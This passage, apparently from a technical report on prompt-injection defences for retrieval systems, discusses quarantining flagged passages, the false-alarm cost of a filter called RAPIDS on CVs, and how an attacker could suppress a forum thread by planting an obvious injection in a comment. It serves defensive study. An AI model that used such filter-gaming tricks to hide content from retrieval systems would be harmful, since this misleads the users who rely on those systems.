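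Quarantining flagged passages could also reduce the delay in a cascade. If the filter flags one of ten passages, the system can answer from the other nine while the judge checks whether the flagged one can be used for future queries. If the flagged passage is the only relevant one, though, the system has to wait for the judge or give a worse answer.

People can limit their review to the cases left after the judge's check, but there may still be many. RAPIDS wrongly flagged 3 of the 1,777 benign CVs. At that rate, a million CVs would produce about 1,700 false alarms alongside roughly 100 real injections, so a reviewer would read about 17 harmless CVs for each injected one. The true ratio could be quite different because this estimate is based on only three errors.

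Removing whole pages creates another risk when many people can edit them. Someone could hide a forum thread from the system by posting an obvious injection in a comment, which would make the filter remove the whole thread. Quarantining only the offending span would keep the rest of the thread available but cause more false alarms.
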